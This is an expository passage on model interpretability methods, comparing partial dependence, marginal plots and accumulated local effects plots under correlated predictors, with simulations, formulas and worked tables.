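A hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the predictors, a × x₁ + b × x₂, and passes it through a curved function. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in all the training cases, only the total a + b matters much for the fit. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give nearly the same sum as weights of 1.5 and −0.5, because the two sums differ only by x₁ − x₂. This difference is typically about 0.07 in size in Apley's data, but it approaches 1 in the empty corners, where the curved function can turn it into a completely different prediction.

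A network's fitted weights depend on its random starting values and on the particular sample. Apley tested this with a second simulation. He kept the design of the tree example but added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome, then fitted a network with ten hidden units. He repeated the procedure 50 times with new data. The cross-validated r² was between 0.965 and 0.975 depending on the data set, about as high as the noise allowed, since even the true function would reach only 0.972.

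In many of the 50 repetitions, the PD curves were nevertheless too inaccurate to be much use for understanding the true effects, while the ALE curves were close to the truth every time. An analyst with only one data set could therefore get a misleading PD curve from a model with an excellent accuracy score.

Hooker and Mentch found the same instability when they fitted 100 networks with 20 hidden units to their two-predictor data. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions was small near the data and grew sharply away from it. They compared this to high-degree polynomials, which often swing widely outside the range of the data. In the ten-predictor simulation, the networks' PD curves also varied more between repetitions when x₁ and x₂ were correlated, and some ICE curves were far from the true lines.

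The main problem for random forests is therefore bias, an error that recurs in every refit. For neural networks it is variance, an error that changes with each refit, so averaging the PD curves of many networks would remove much of it. Averaging more forests would not remove their bias.

These networks were small even by the standards of 2016 and 2019, but the problem still occurs in applications. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) concerns models that infer an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum. The predictors are the spectrum's values in neighbouring wavelength bands. A very high reading at 4.3 micrometres occurs only if the atmosphere is rich in carbon dioxide, and then the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 are high too. An ICE curve raises the 4.3 reading alone, which creates physically impossible spectra, and the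 models' predictions for these spectra are erratic.

### Models with the right form

A linear model predicts in empty regions by extending a plane. Since it is additive, correlation doesn't distort the shape of its PD curves. Hooker and Mentch state a theorem that, for least squares, the PD curve for each predictor is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient. In their ten-predictor simulation, the linear models gave correct results whether or not x₁ and x₂ were correlated.

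The theorem concerns the fitted coefficient, which is an estimate. With two predictors and a correlation of 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3, so the standard error of each slope is √5.3 = 2.3 times as large as with independent predictors. The errors in the two slopes also tend to offset each other, so if the line for x₁ is too steep, the line for x₂ is probably too flat. But this uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, and regression software reports it.

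A linear model extrapolates reliably only to the extent that the effects are linear. Apley makes a similar point about formulas in general. Extrapolation from his simulated data might be reliable if the analyst fitted a simple formula of the correct type, with one term for x₁ and one for x₂², but it is hard to know that the type is correct.

Suppose the analyst uses x₁² + x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂². The difference between the formulas is (x₁ − x₂) × (1 − x₁ − x₂), which is small near the line x₂ = x₁. In Apley's noisy data its typical size is 0.04, less than half the size of the noise. The wrong formula would have an r² of 0.967, within the range of the neural networks' scores. But its PD curves would show a parabola for x₁ and a straight line for x₂, the reverse of the truth. With 200 cases, a direct comparison would still favour the right formula, but an analyst who never thought of that formula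 would see nothing suspicious in the wrong one's r².

In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revision of Hooker and Mentch's paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue that a large bias requires both a flexible learning method and correlated predictors. This needs qualifying for PD curves, because the swapped formula is not flexible. Even a rigid model needs roughly the right form to predict reasonably well away from the data.

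### Boosted trees and splines in 2026

The early simulations mostly present their PD results as graphs. In March 2026, Heiß and colleagues quantified the errors using two more recent tools: XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and a spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single predictors and smooth surfaces for pairs of predictors.

One of their settings matches the running case of two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9. Two further predictors were independent and had no effect. The outcome was

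x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁ × x₂ + noise

Since x₂ averages zero, the last product contributes nothing to the true PD curve for x₁, which is a straight line with slope 1. Heiß and colleagues shifted each curve to average zero, then measured the mean squared difference between the estimated and true curves. On this scale, a flat curve would have an error of about 1.

They fitted each type of model with carefully tuned settings and with settings chosen to make it overfit, meaning that it followed the noise in the training data and predicted new cases less well. They repeated everything 30 times. The table gives the results for PD calculated on held-out cases.

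| Model | Cases | Error of the PD curve for x₁ | Share of the error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.301 | 96% |
| Tuned XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.180 | 98% |
| Tuned spline model | 1,250 | 0.009 | 12% |
| Tuned spline model | 10,000 | 0.002 | 26% |
| Overfitted XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.103 | 70% |
| Overfitted spline model | 10,000 | 0.225 | 2% |

With 1,250 cases, calculating PD on the training cases instead gave errors of 0.281 for tuned XGBoost and 0.005 for the tuned spline model. Either way, XGBoost's curve was typically off by more than 0.5, on a line that runs from about −2 to 2 over most of the data.

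The interaction term probably explains much of this. Because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in real cases, their product x₁ × x₂ is almost the same as the average of their squares, (x₁² + x₂²)/2. The difference is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which has a standard deviation of only 0.14 among real cases, compared with about 0.45 for the noise. So a model that uses the squares instead of the product predicts real cases almost as well. Its PD curve for x₁ would be x₁ + x₁²/2 instead of a straight line, an error of 0.5 on the same scale. XGBoost's error of 0.3 suggests that it learned the product only partly. The tuned spline model can represent the product as a smooth surface, which extends sensibly into the corners even when fitted along the diagonal.

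The overfitted spline model had the same components as the tuned one, but with 10,000 cases its error was about a hundred times as large, and almost all of that error was variance. A model with the right form can therefore still have a large error if its fit is unconstrained where there are no data.

The model that predicts new cases best doesn't always give the most accurate PD curves. With 10,000 cases, the overfitted XGBoost model predicted new cases less well than the tuned one, but its PD error for x₁ was smaller, at 0.10 against 0.18. For x₂, the tuned model had the smaller error, at 0.12 against 0.27.

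Two other settings in the study by Heiß and colleagues had independent predictors. One was a standard test function for regression methods and the other a physics formula for wave interference. In both, the error of tuned XGBoost for x₁ was about 0.04 with 1,250 cases and below 0.01 with 10,000. The comparison suggests that extrapolation may have contributed to XGBoost's errors in the correlated setting, but the study, which was mainly about whether to calculate PD on training or held-out cases, did not isolate it as the cause.

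These errors need rescaling because the true curves have larger variances, about 4.7 for the test function and 4.0 for the physics formula, compared with 1 for the correlated setting.

| Setting | Error as a share of the true curve's variance, 1,250 cases | The same, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.9 | 30% | 18% |
| Test function, independent predictors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Physics formula, independent predictors | 1.0% | 0.2% |

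With eight times as many cases, the error fell by about 80% in the independent settings but only by 40% in the correlated one. Extrapolation would produce this pattern, since most of the extra cases land where the data are already dense. But the formulas also differ between the settings, so this comparison alone can't attribute the whole difference to correlation. In the correlated setting, the ALE curves for x₁ from the same XGBoost models also point to extrapolation. Their errors were 0.05 or less, so the models were evidently accurate enough near the data.

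### Refitting and reconstruction as checks

An analyst with real data doesn't know the true curve but can check whether equally good models give the same curve. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) does this by plotting the PD curve of every model in a *Rashomon set*, a collection of models that predict almost equally well. Where the curves diverge, the data don't determine the relationship. This check would have exposed the problem with Apley's neural networks at once.

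It works less well when the error is mostly bias. In the correlated setting of Heiß and colleagues, the PD curves of tuned XGBoost with 1,250 cases had a typical spread of 0.11 between refits, but were off by 0.54. Plotted together, they would form a narrow band around the wrong curve. Including different types of model helps, because a spline model would have produced a different curve from XGBoost in this example. Even then, agreement is reassuring only if the models extrapolate in different ways.

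Another check is to reconstruct the model from its PD curves. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, centre the curves, add up their heights at a given case's predictor values, and compare the total with the model's prediction. They prove that if the predictors are independent, no other sum of one-predictor curves is closer to the model on average. Any remaining difference is then due to interactions.

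This guarantee fails when predictors are dependent, and Selbæk and Hammer found that the reconstruction could then be worse than always predicting the model's average. One possible reason is that PD curves include wrong predictions made away from the data in their averages.

A reconstruction from PD curves can be poor even when the model extrapolates correctly. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², and this is also the true relationship. For the two normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, the average prediction for real cases with x₁ = 2 is 0.23. PD at x₁ = 2 is 5, because it includes many cases in which the two predictors are far apart. The reconstruction has an R² of about −90, although every prediction in the average is correct. Hooker and colleagues distinguish two effects of correlation. The average includes unrealistic combinations, even if the function is known exactly,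 and a fitted model's predictions for those combinations may be wrong. More data or a better model can reduce the second effect but not the first.

Selbæk and Hammer also propose a test that doesn't require estimating the predictors' distribution. The analyst multiplies each PD curve by a coefficient, chooses the coefficients by least squares so that the sum matches the model's predictions on the training cases, and checks whether these coefficients improve the match on new cases. With independent predictors and enough data, the best coefficients are all 1, so there should be no improvement. For (x₁ − x₂)², the best coefficients are about 0.006, which shrinks both curves to almost nothing. For an additive model, the coefficients stay at 1 even with strongly correlated predictors, so the test detects dependence only when it affects the curves. Noise in the PD estimates or a coarse grid can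 also produce an apparent improvement, and Selbæk and Hammer advise calibrating the test separately for each type of model.

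## What happens when the average is taken over the conditional distribution?

An obvious way to keep unrealistic combinations out of the average is to use only cases that really have the value being plotted. For the point at x₁ = 2, the analyst averages the predictions for cases with an x₁ close to 2 and ignores the rest. The result is a *marginal plot*, or *M plot*. It replaces the marginal density of x₂ in the PD formula with the conditional density:

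M(x₁) = ∫ f(x₁, x₂) p(x₂ | x₁) dx₂

Averaging over the conditional distribution removes almost all of the extrapolation. But the curve for x₁ then also includes the effects of every predictor correlated with x₁, which is why Friedman rejected this average.

The six-case table from the first section, where f = x₁ × x₂, shows both. Splitting the range of x₁ from 0 to 1 into three equal bins puts two cases in each. In the lowest bin, both cases have an x₂ of 0.2, so the M plot's value at the bin's midpoint is 0.167 × 0.2 = 0.033.

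| Midpoint of the bin | x₂ of both cases in the bin | M plot | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.417 |

The M plot no longer uses pairs such as (0.9, 0.2). But it rises by 0.63 between the first and last midpoints, while PD rises by 0.33. The extra rise comes from x₂, which increases along with x₁.

The name "marginal plot", or M plot, is confusing because the plot averages over a conditional distribution. Apley explains that "marginal" refers to the joint distribution of the outcome and x₁, which remains after marginalising over x₂. People who call PD plots "marginal" mean the marginal distribution of x₂. M plots are also called conditional plots, bivariate plots and local-dependence profiles.

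### Why a simple smoother is enough

With ten predictors, the conditional density in the formula has nine dimensions and would be very hard to estimate. *Shapley Curves* (2022) notes that methods which integrate a full model must estimate conditional densities when the predictors are dependent. Analysts do this by, for example, assuming a normal distribution or using a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions.

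An M plot for one predictor shows M(x₁), the average prediction among cases with a given x₁. The analyst can therefore run the model once on the real cases, plot the predictions against x₁ and draw a smooth curve through the points. The real cases already contain the right combinations of the other predictors. In the R package documented in *Effect Plots* (Mayer, 2025), the function for M plots takes only the predictor's values and a list of predictions, and never calls the model. With 1,000 cases, an M plot needs 1,000 predictions, while a PD curve needs up to a million.

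Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, point out that this is ordinary regression with a single predictor. Analysts can therefore use standard tools such as regression splines or LOESS, which fits a simple curve to the points near each position. The paper also shows that if f gives the true average outcome for every combination of predictors, then M(x₁) is the average outcome among cases with that x₁. An analyst could then draw the same curve from the raw data without any model.

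This equality holds only on the scale of the outcome. Many models for yes-or-no outcomes work with log-odds, and averaging those gives a different answer. For example, the average of the predicted probabilities 0.5 and 0.99 is 0.745, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.91.

### How much of the curve belongs to other predictors

For the two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the fitted model is f = b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × x₂. Since x₂ averages zero overall, PD is b₁ × x₁. Among cases with a given x₁, however, x₂ averages 0.9 × x₁, so

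M(x₁) = b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × 0.9 × x₁ = (b₁ + 0.9 × b₂) × x₁

| Model | PD slope for x₁ | M slope for x₁ | M slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| x₁ − 2 × x₂ | 1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |

In the second row, the model never uses x₁, yet the M plot for x₁ is almost as steep as the one for x₂. Whether that is an error depends on whether the curve is meant to describe the model or the data. In the third row, two equal and opposite effects nearly cancel, so both predictors look unimportant. In the last row, the slope for x₁ has the wrong sign. Raising x₁ alone always raises the prediction, but cases with a high x₁ usually also have a high x₂, which lowers the prediction by more.

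For normal predictors with other standard deviations, the 0.9 in Liu, Chen and colleagues' results becomes ρ × σ₂/σ₁, the slope of a regression of x₂ on x₁. With more predictors, each one adds its coefficient times its own regression slope on x₁ to the M slope, so many weak correlations can add up. If ten other predictors each have a correlation of 0.3 with x₁ and are otherwise unrelated to each other, and all eleven coefficients are 1, the M slope for x₁ is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, while PD gives the correct slope of 1. The extrapolation behind the PD curve is mild here, with an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 13 for PD points and 11 for real cases. Switching to an M plot would remove that extrapolation but make the slope four times too steep as a measure of x₁'s own effect.

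Other predictors can change the shape of the curve as well as its slope. Apley drew M plots for the tree he had fitted to 200 cases near the line x₂ = x₁, where the outcome was x₁ + x₂². The M plots for x₁ and x₂ were close to each other, and each combined the two effects. This matches the formula, under which both curves should be close to x + x² because x₂ is nearly equal to x₁. That curve rises by 2 between 0 and 1, whereas each true effect rises by 1. The M plots avoided the empty corners that had distorted the tree's PD curves, but they were no better at showing the separate effects.

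An M plot can show one predictor's effect as another's even when the two are uncorrelated, just as extrapolation can occur without correlation. For example, if x₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero and x₂ = x₁², their correlation is zero. If the model is f = x₂, the M plot for x₁ is still a parabola, even though the model does not use x₁.

When two predictors interact, the mixture of their effects in the M plot varies along the curve. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, a textbook chapter, uses the model f = (x₁ + 1) × x₂, with x₂ equal to x₁ and both spread evenly between −1 and 1. PD is zero everywhere because x₂ averages zero. The M plot is (x₁ + 1) × x₁, which falls slightly at first and then rises to 2. Its slope is −1 at the left end, all due to x₁, and 3 at the right end, where x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2.

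Liu, Chen and colleagues derive this split in general, assuming that each of the other predictors is a smooth function of x₁ plus independent noise. The slope of the M plot is then the average local effect of x₁ plus a "cross effect" for every other predictor. Each cross effect is the model's sensitivity to that predictor times how fast the predictor tends to change with x₁. Accumulated local effects plots isolate the average local effect of x₁ by averaging differences between predictions.

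### Omitted variable bias

Statisticians know this problem from regression. Suppose the outcome is b₁ × x₁ + b₂ × x₂ plus noise, and an analyst regresses it on x₁ alone. The estimated slope tends towards b₁ + 0.9 × b₂, because it includes the part of x₂'s effect that is correlated with x₁. The excess, 0.9 × b₂, is the *omitted variable bias*. It arises only if the omitted variable affects the outcome and is correlated with the included one.

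Measuring x₂ and adding it to the model, the usual remedy for omitted-variable bias in ordinary regression, doesn't help here because the model may already include x₂ with exactly the right coefficient. The plot omits x₂ after the model is fitted, by averaging over it without holding it fixed. More data or a more accurate model would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of the two predictors' effects.

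In the test by Heiß and colleagues, for example, an M plot would have avoided the extrapolation that probably distorted XGBoost's PD curve for x₁. But for their outcome, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁ × x₂, the exact M curve is x₁ + 1.3 × x₁² plus a constant, which falls until x₁ is about −0.4 and then rises steeply. The true PD curve is a straight line, so readers could learn little about it from even an accurate estimate of the M curve.

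In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) gave what they describe as the first formal demonstration of M plots for survival models. These models predict the probability that a patient is still alive, or free of a disease, at each point in time. The M plot therefore has one curve for each time, and each point on a curve is the average predicted survival probability among patients with similar values of the predictor.

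Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with two highly correlated predictors that had equally strong but opposite effects on the risk of death, then fitted a random survival forest. Its PD curves suggested small effects, with survival probabilities changing by less than 0.2, which they attributed to averaging over unrealistic combinations of the predictors. ALE plots recovered both effects.

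Langbein and colleagues give the formula for the M plot and warn of omitted variable bias, but their figures for this simulation show only PD and ALE curves. Judging by the row for x₁ − x₂ in the table above, the M curves would probably have been nearly flat too, because the opposite effects cancel among patients with a given value of one biomarker. A model that extrapolated better could have corrected the PD curves, but the M curves would have stayed flat.

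### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Few cases have an x₁ of exactly 2, so the analyst has to include cases with similar values. Apley gives a simple estimator:

M(x₁) ≈ average of f(x₁, x₂ of case i) over all cases i in a small neighbourhood of x₁

It sets the x₁ of each neighbouring case to the value being plotted, as in the six-case calculation. Averaging the unaltered predictions in each bin instead would have given 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64. The two versions agree when the neighbourhood is narrow.

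A narrow neighbourhood may contain too few cases. Out of 1,000 cases with a standard normal x₁, about 80 have x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1, but only about 11 have x₁ between 1.9 and 2.1. For the model f = x₂, the standard error of the M plot is about 0.05 at x₁ = 0 and 0.13 at x₁ = 2. Widening the neighbourhood reduces this noise but includes cases whose x₂ is typical of other x₁ values.

Neighbourhoods with hard edges also make the curve jump whenever a case enters or leaves. A *kernel* estimator avoids the jumps by including every case and giving nearby ones more weight:

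M(x₁) ≈ [sum of wᵢ × f(x₁, x₂ of case i)] / [sum of wᵢ]

A common choice for the weight wᵢ is a normal density with standard deviation s, evaluated at the distance between x₁ and the case's own value. The R package ingredients uses this method for its *conditional dependence profiles*. According to its source code, *aggregate profiles*, the package divides the distances by the range of the plotted values and then applies a standard deviation called the "span", which is 0.25 by default. For a categorical predictor, it gives a weight of 1 to cases in the plotted category and 0 to all others, so a profile for winter would use only winter days.

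The default span is very wide for the two normal predictors. If the plotted values run from −3 to 3, their range is 6 and s is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is larger than the standard deviation of x₁ itself. The weighted cases then have an average x₁ well below the value being plotted when that value is high. For normal predictors, the average is x₁/(1 + s²), so the slope of the profile is

b₁ + 0.9 × b₂ / (1 + s²)

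As s grows, the second term vanishes and the profile approaches the PD curve. The table shows this for the model f = x₂, which does not use x₁. The last column gives the weighted share of points at x₁ = 2 that fall in the band of x₂ values that contains 95% of real cases.

| Span | s | Slope for x₁ | Share of points inside the band at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact M plot | 0 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 89% |
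| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 71% |
| 0.25 (default) | 1.5 | 0.28 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.09 | 21% |
| PD | no limit | 0 | 17% |

With the default span, the profile is closer to PD than to the M plot. About two thirds of the weight at x₁ = 2 goes to combinations outside the band, so someone who chose a conditional profile to avoid extrapolation would still get a lot of it. Narrowing the span puts the weight on fewer cases, and the package uses only 500 by default, according to the manual page *conditional_dependence*.

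*Simulated data, real problem*, ModelOriented's tutorial for the package, compares spans of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. It uses the model (x₁ + 1) × x₂ again, this time with two nearly identical predictors spread between −5 and 5. At x₁ = 5 the exact M plot reaches 30. With a large, evenly spread sample, the three spans would give about 25, 18 and 8, and PD would give zero. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the span, which a reader of the finished plot may not know.

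The textbook chapter's real estate example probably has the same problem. It models the price per square metre of apartments with a random forest, and the conditional profile for floor area is steeper than the PD curve. The chapter attributes this to correlated predictors such as the number of rooms. Its code doesn't set a span, so the profile presumably used the default. A narrower span might have shown a larger gap between the two curves.

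Smoothing the unaltered predictions avoids extrapolation at any kernel width because every prediction is for a real case. However, a weighted average of these predictions still flattens the curve if the kernel is too wide. With s = 1.5, a true slope of 1.9 would shrink to 0.58. Fitting a straight line to the nearby points, as LOESS can, avoids this flattening when the M curve is straight, but the width still affects the result when the curve bends.

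### What an M plot can answer

An M plot shows the model's average prediction for real cases with a given value of x₁. Suppose a clinic's model uses two blood tests, but only the first result has arrived. The M plot gives the average prediction for patients with that result, which reflects the second-test results they are likely to have. PD would also average over second-test results that such patients almost never have.

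It is also the best summary of the model by x₁ alone, in the sense of least squares. Let g(x₁) be any other curve. Then, averaging over real cases,

average of (f − g)² = average of (f − M)² + average of (M − g)²

The cross term is zero because, among cases with the same x₁, M − g is constant and f − M averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, and the second is smallest when g equals M, so no other curve in x₁ comes closer to the model's predictions than M.

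In the running example with f = x₁ + x₂, the M plot for x₁ accounts for 95% of the variance of the predictions, and the PD curve, shifted to match the mean prediction, accounts for 74%. With f = x₂, the M plot for x₁ still accounts for 81% and the PD curve for none, so a predictor can be a good guide to a model's predictions even if the model doesn't use it.

Each M plot is the best summary only when used alone, because adding several together counts shared effects more than once. For f = x₁ + x₂, the two M plots add up to 1.9 × (x₁ + x₂), almost twice the actual prediction, with an R² of only 0.19. The two PD curves add up to exactly f.

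M plots also depend on the population. If the correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the M slope for the unused predictor would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 even though the model had not changed. A curve drawn for one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's, even if both use the same model.

Because an M plot averages predictions for real cases, an analyst can compare it with the observed outcomes. Mayer's package can plot the average prediction and the average observed outcome in each bin. In a tutorial on CRAN, the main archive for R packages, the two averages are close for a boosted tree model of insurance claims, and the tutorial cites this as a sign that the model is doing well. A gap in a bin would show that the model's predictions are systematically too high or too low for those cases.

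An M plot can't show which predictor the model relies on. If the cases lie on the line x₂ = x₁, the functions x₁ + x₂, 2 × x₁ and 2 × x₂ fit them equally well and have the same M plot for x₁, with a slope of 2, even though their PD curves differ. For the same reason, an M plot wouldn't show that someone had altered a model only away from the data.

The CRAN tutorial suggests comparing the average predictions with the PD or ALE curve to see whether an apparent effect comes mainly from the plotted predictor or from correlated ones. For f = x₂, an M slope of 0.9 and a PD slope of zero would correctly show that the effect comes from x₂. But with a flexible model, part of the gap between the M plot and PD may come from bad predictions away from the data, so the comparison with PD is reliable only if the model extrapolates well.

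## How do accumulated local effects plots isolate one predictor?

An *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plot uses the same cases as an M plot but averages changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. For each case with an x₁ near a given value, the analyst moves x₁ by a small amount, keeps the other predictors fixed and records how much the prediction changes. The analyst then averages these changes at each value of x₁ and adds up the averages from left to right to get the curve. A correlated predictor has the same value before and after x₁ moves, so its own effect cancels. Apley introduced the method in 2016 and published the final version with Jingyu Zhu in 2020.

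### The definition, from the inside out

For a smooth model with two predictors, the definition is

ALE(x₁) = ∫ [ ∫ f₁(z, x₂) p(x₂ | z) dx₂ ] dz − constant

where the outer integral runs from the lower end of the data up to x₁.

The innermost term, f₁(z, x₂), is the *local effect*, the rate at which the prediction changes as x₁ moves away from z while x₂ stays fixed. It is the partial derivative of f with respect to x₁. For f = x₁ × x₂, the local effect is x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the prediction when x₂ is 0.8.

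The inner integral averages the local effects over the conditional distribution of x₂, just as an M plot averages predictions. For two standard normal predictors with a correlation of 0.9, the average at z = 2 uses x₂ values around 1.8 and almost never negative ones.

The outer integral accumulates these averages, turning a series of slopes into a curve. Moving the starting point only shifts the curve up or down, and the constant then centres the curve so that its average over the cases is zero. Analysts who prefer the scale of the predictions can add the average prediction back, as Apley does in some of his plots.

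Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives*, a talk about Apley's paper, defines the ALE curve by its slope. At any x₁, the slope is the average local effect among cases with that x₁. The slope of a PD curve is the average local effect among all cases, including those with a very different x₁. The slope of an M plot is based on cases with that x₁, but adds the cross effects of the correlated predictors.

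The derivative formula doesn't work for decision trees, because their predictions are flat within each leaf and jump at the splits. Apley's general definition replaces the derivative with the difference in prediction across a short interval, then lets the intervals shrink. For a tree, the ALE curve is a sum of jumps, each averaged over the cases whose x₁ is at the split.

### The algorithm

In practice, the analyst uses a fixed number of intervals, K, and proceeds as follows.

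1. Divide the range of x₁ into K bins. Apley puts the edges at quantiles, so that every bin contains about the same number of cases.
2. Run the model twice for each case, once with x₁ at the lower edge of the case's bin and once with x₁ at the upper edge. Keep the case's other predictors as they are.
3. Subtract the lower-edge prediction from the upper-edge one, and average these differences within each bin.
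4. Add up the averages from the leftmost bin to the one that contains the value of interest.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the cases.

In the six-case table from the first section, where f = x₁ × x₂, dividing the x₁ range from 0 to 1 into thirds gives three bins with two cases each. Both cases in a bin have the same x₂, so moving x₁ from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge changes f by the same amount for each.

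| Bin for x₁ | x₂ of both cases | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference | Running total (ALE before centring) | PD at upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both curves rise by 0.5 in total, but PD is a straight line and ALE gets steeper. The PD slope is 0.5 everywhere, the overall average of x₂. The ALE slope in each bin is the average x₂ of the cases in that bin, which rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The totals match because the bins are equally wide and hold equal numbers of cases, so the three ALE slopes also average 0.5. With unevenly spread data, the totals would generally differ.

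The table also shows what ALE leaves out. At x₁ = 1/3, the prediction is 0.067 for the cases in the first bin and 0.167 for those in the second. This gap of 0.1 comes from x₂, which goes from 0.2 to 0.5, because x₁ is the same on both sides. Another gap, of 0.2, occurs at x₁ = 2/3. An M plot follows the real cases from left to right, so it would show the prediction climbing from 0 to 0.8. ALE keeps the 0.5 that comes from moving x₁ and leaves out the 0.3 from the gaps.

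The final step centres the curve by subtracting the average running total across cases. In Apley's formula, each case takes the running total at the upper edge of its bin. These totals average 0.267, so the centred curve runs from −0.267 to 0.233.

Three bins are far too few for real data, since a case may have to move by up to a third of the range. With narrower bins, the altered cases stay very close to the real ones. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, if the bins are 0.2 wide, the ALE points have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2.07, compared with 2 for real cases and 10.5 for PD points.

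### Variants for smooth models and categories

If the model is differentiable, as most neural networks are, the analyst can calculate the derivative at each real case instead of the difference in predictions between bin edges. *RHALE* (2023) describes this method, called Differential ALE. The method creates no altered cases, even with wide bins, and the analyst can change the bins without running the model again. It doesn't work for trees, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists.

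The textbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives a smoothed version without bins. At each grid point, this version calculates the difference for every case and gives more weight to cases with a similar x₁. If the weights spread too widely, they can bring back the extrapolation. For f = x₁ × x₂ and normal predictors, weights with a standard deviation of s divide the curve's height by 1 + s². At s = 1.5, the spread that a common software default produced for M plots in the last section, the curve would be less than a third of its proper height and close to PD's flat line.

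In the chapter's apartment example, the ALE and PD profiles for floor area and number of rooms run parallel. The chapter takes this as a sign that the random forest is additive in these two predictors. That may be true, but wide weights would also make the two profiles more similar.

For a categorical predictor, the analyst first has to decide which categories are neighbours. If the categories were months in alphabetical order, the algorithm would change April cases to August and compute predictions for August days with April weather. Apley's R package, ALEPlot, chooses the order by measuring how much the distributions of the other predictors differ between each pair of categories, then using multidimensional scaling to place similar categories close together on a line.

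### Why the correlated predictor's effect cancels

Take f = x₁ + x₂², the relationship in Apley's simulations. For a case in a bin that runs from a to b, the difference is

(b + x₂²) − (a + x₂²) = b − a

The x₂² term cancels whatever its value and however closely x₂ follows x₁. Adding up the widths of the bins gives x₁ plus a constant, which is the true effect. The same calculation for x₂ gives differences of b² − a², which add up to x₂². By contrast, the exact M plot for x₁ in the example with a correlation of 0.9 is x₁ + 0.81 × x₁² + 0.19, because x₂² tends to be large when x₁ is far from zero.

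Statisticians use the same method in experiments. To measure the effect of a diet, they can weigh each person before and after it, so that height, age and build cancel out. Comparing dieters with other people would mix in those differences. An M plot has this problem because its values at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2 come from different cases.

The cancellation works for any additive model. If f is a sum of one function per predictor, each ALE curve equals the corresponding function up to a constant. Apley calls this *additive recovery*. For the four linear models in the last section (x₁ + x₂, x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − 2 × x₂), the ALE slopes for x₁ are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the same as the PD slopes.

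PD also has additive recovery, so the two methods agree for any model that is additive everywhere. They differ when a fitted model is additive near the data but erratic elsewhere, because PD also averages over unrealistic combinations, whereas ALE only uses predictions close to real cases. The third section described two models that differ only where x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1.5, a region with about one real case in 2,500. Their PD curves were 0.69 apart at x₁ = 2, but with narrow bins and 1,000 cases their ALE curves would probably coincide.

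Apley and Zhu point out in the lecture slides *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models* that ALE recovers the effect of x₁ as long as x₁ is not part of an interaction, so the model doesn't have to be additive in all its predictors. For f = x₁² + x₂ × x₃, for example, the ALE curve for x₁ is x₁² minus a constant, even if all three predictors are correlated.

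Zhao relates the cancellation to a concept from causal inference, the *natural direct effect*. This is the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ keeps the value it would have had without the change. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from exercise and weight, and exercise also reduces weight. The ALE curve for exercise excludes the benefit that comes through lower weight. Zhao adds that this causal reading requires assuming that nothing else influences both exercise and weight.

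### Results in the original simulations

In both of Apley's simulations from the third section, the cases lie close to the line x₂ = x₁ and the true relationship is x₁ + x₂². The ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, while extrapolation made the PD curves less accurate.

Apley and Zhu's slides show the top of the regression tree from the first simulation, which helps explain the result. The tree splits on x₂ first and on x₁ only within narrow ranges of x₂. The table shows three of the splits on x₁. The shares are calculated from the simulation's design, and each step is the jump multiplied by one of the shares.

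| Split on x₁ at | Applies if x₂ is | Jump in prediction | Share of cases near the split with such an x₂ | Share of all cases with such an x₂ | Step in ALE curve | Step in PD curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | below 0.345 | 0.240 | 98% | 35% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.48 | 0.345 to 0.595 | 0.272 | 92% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.695 | 0.595 to 0.81 | 0.240 | 87% | 22% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | | 0.70 | 0.20 |

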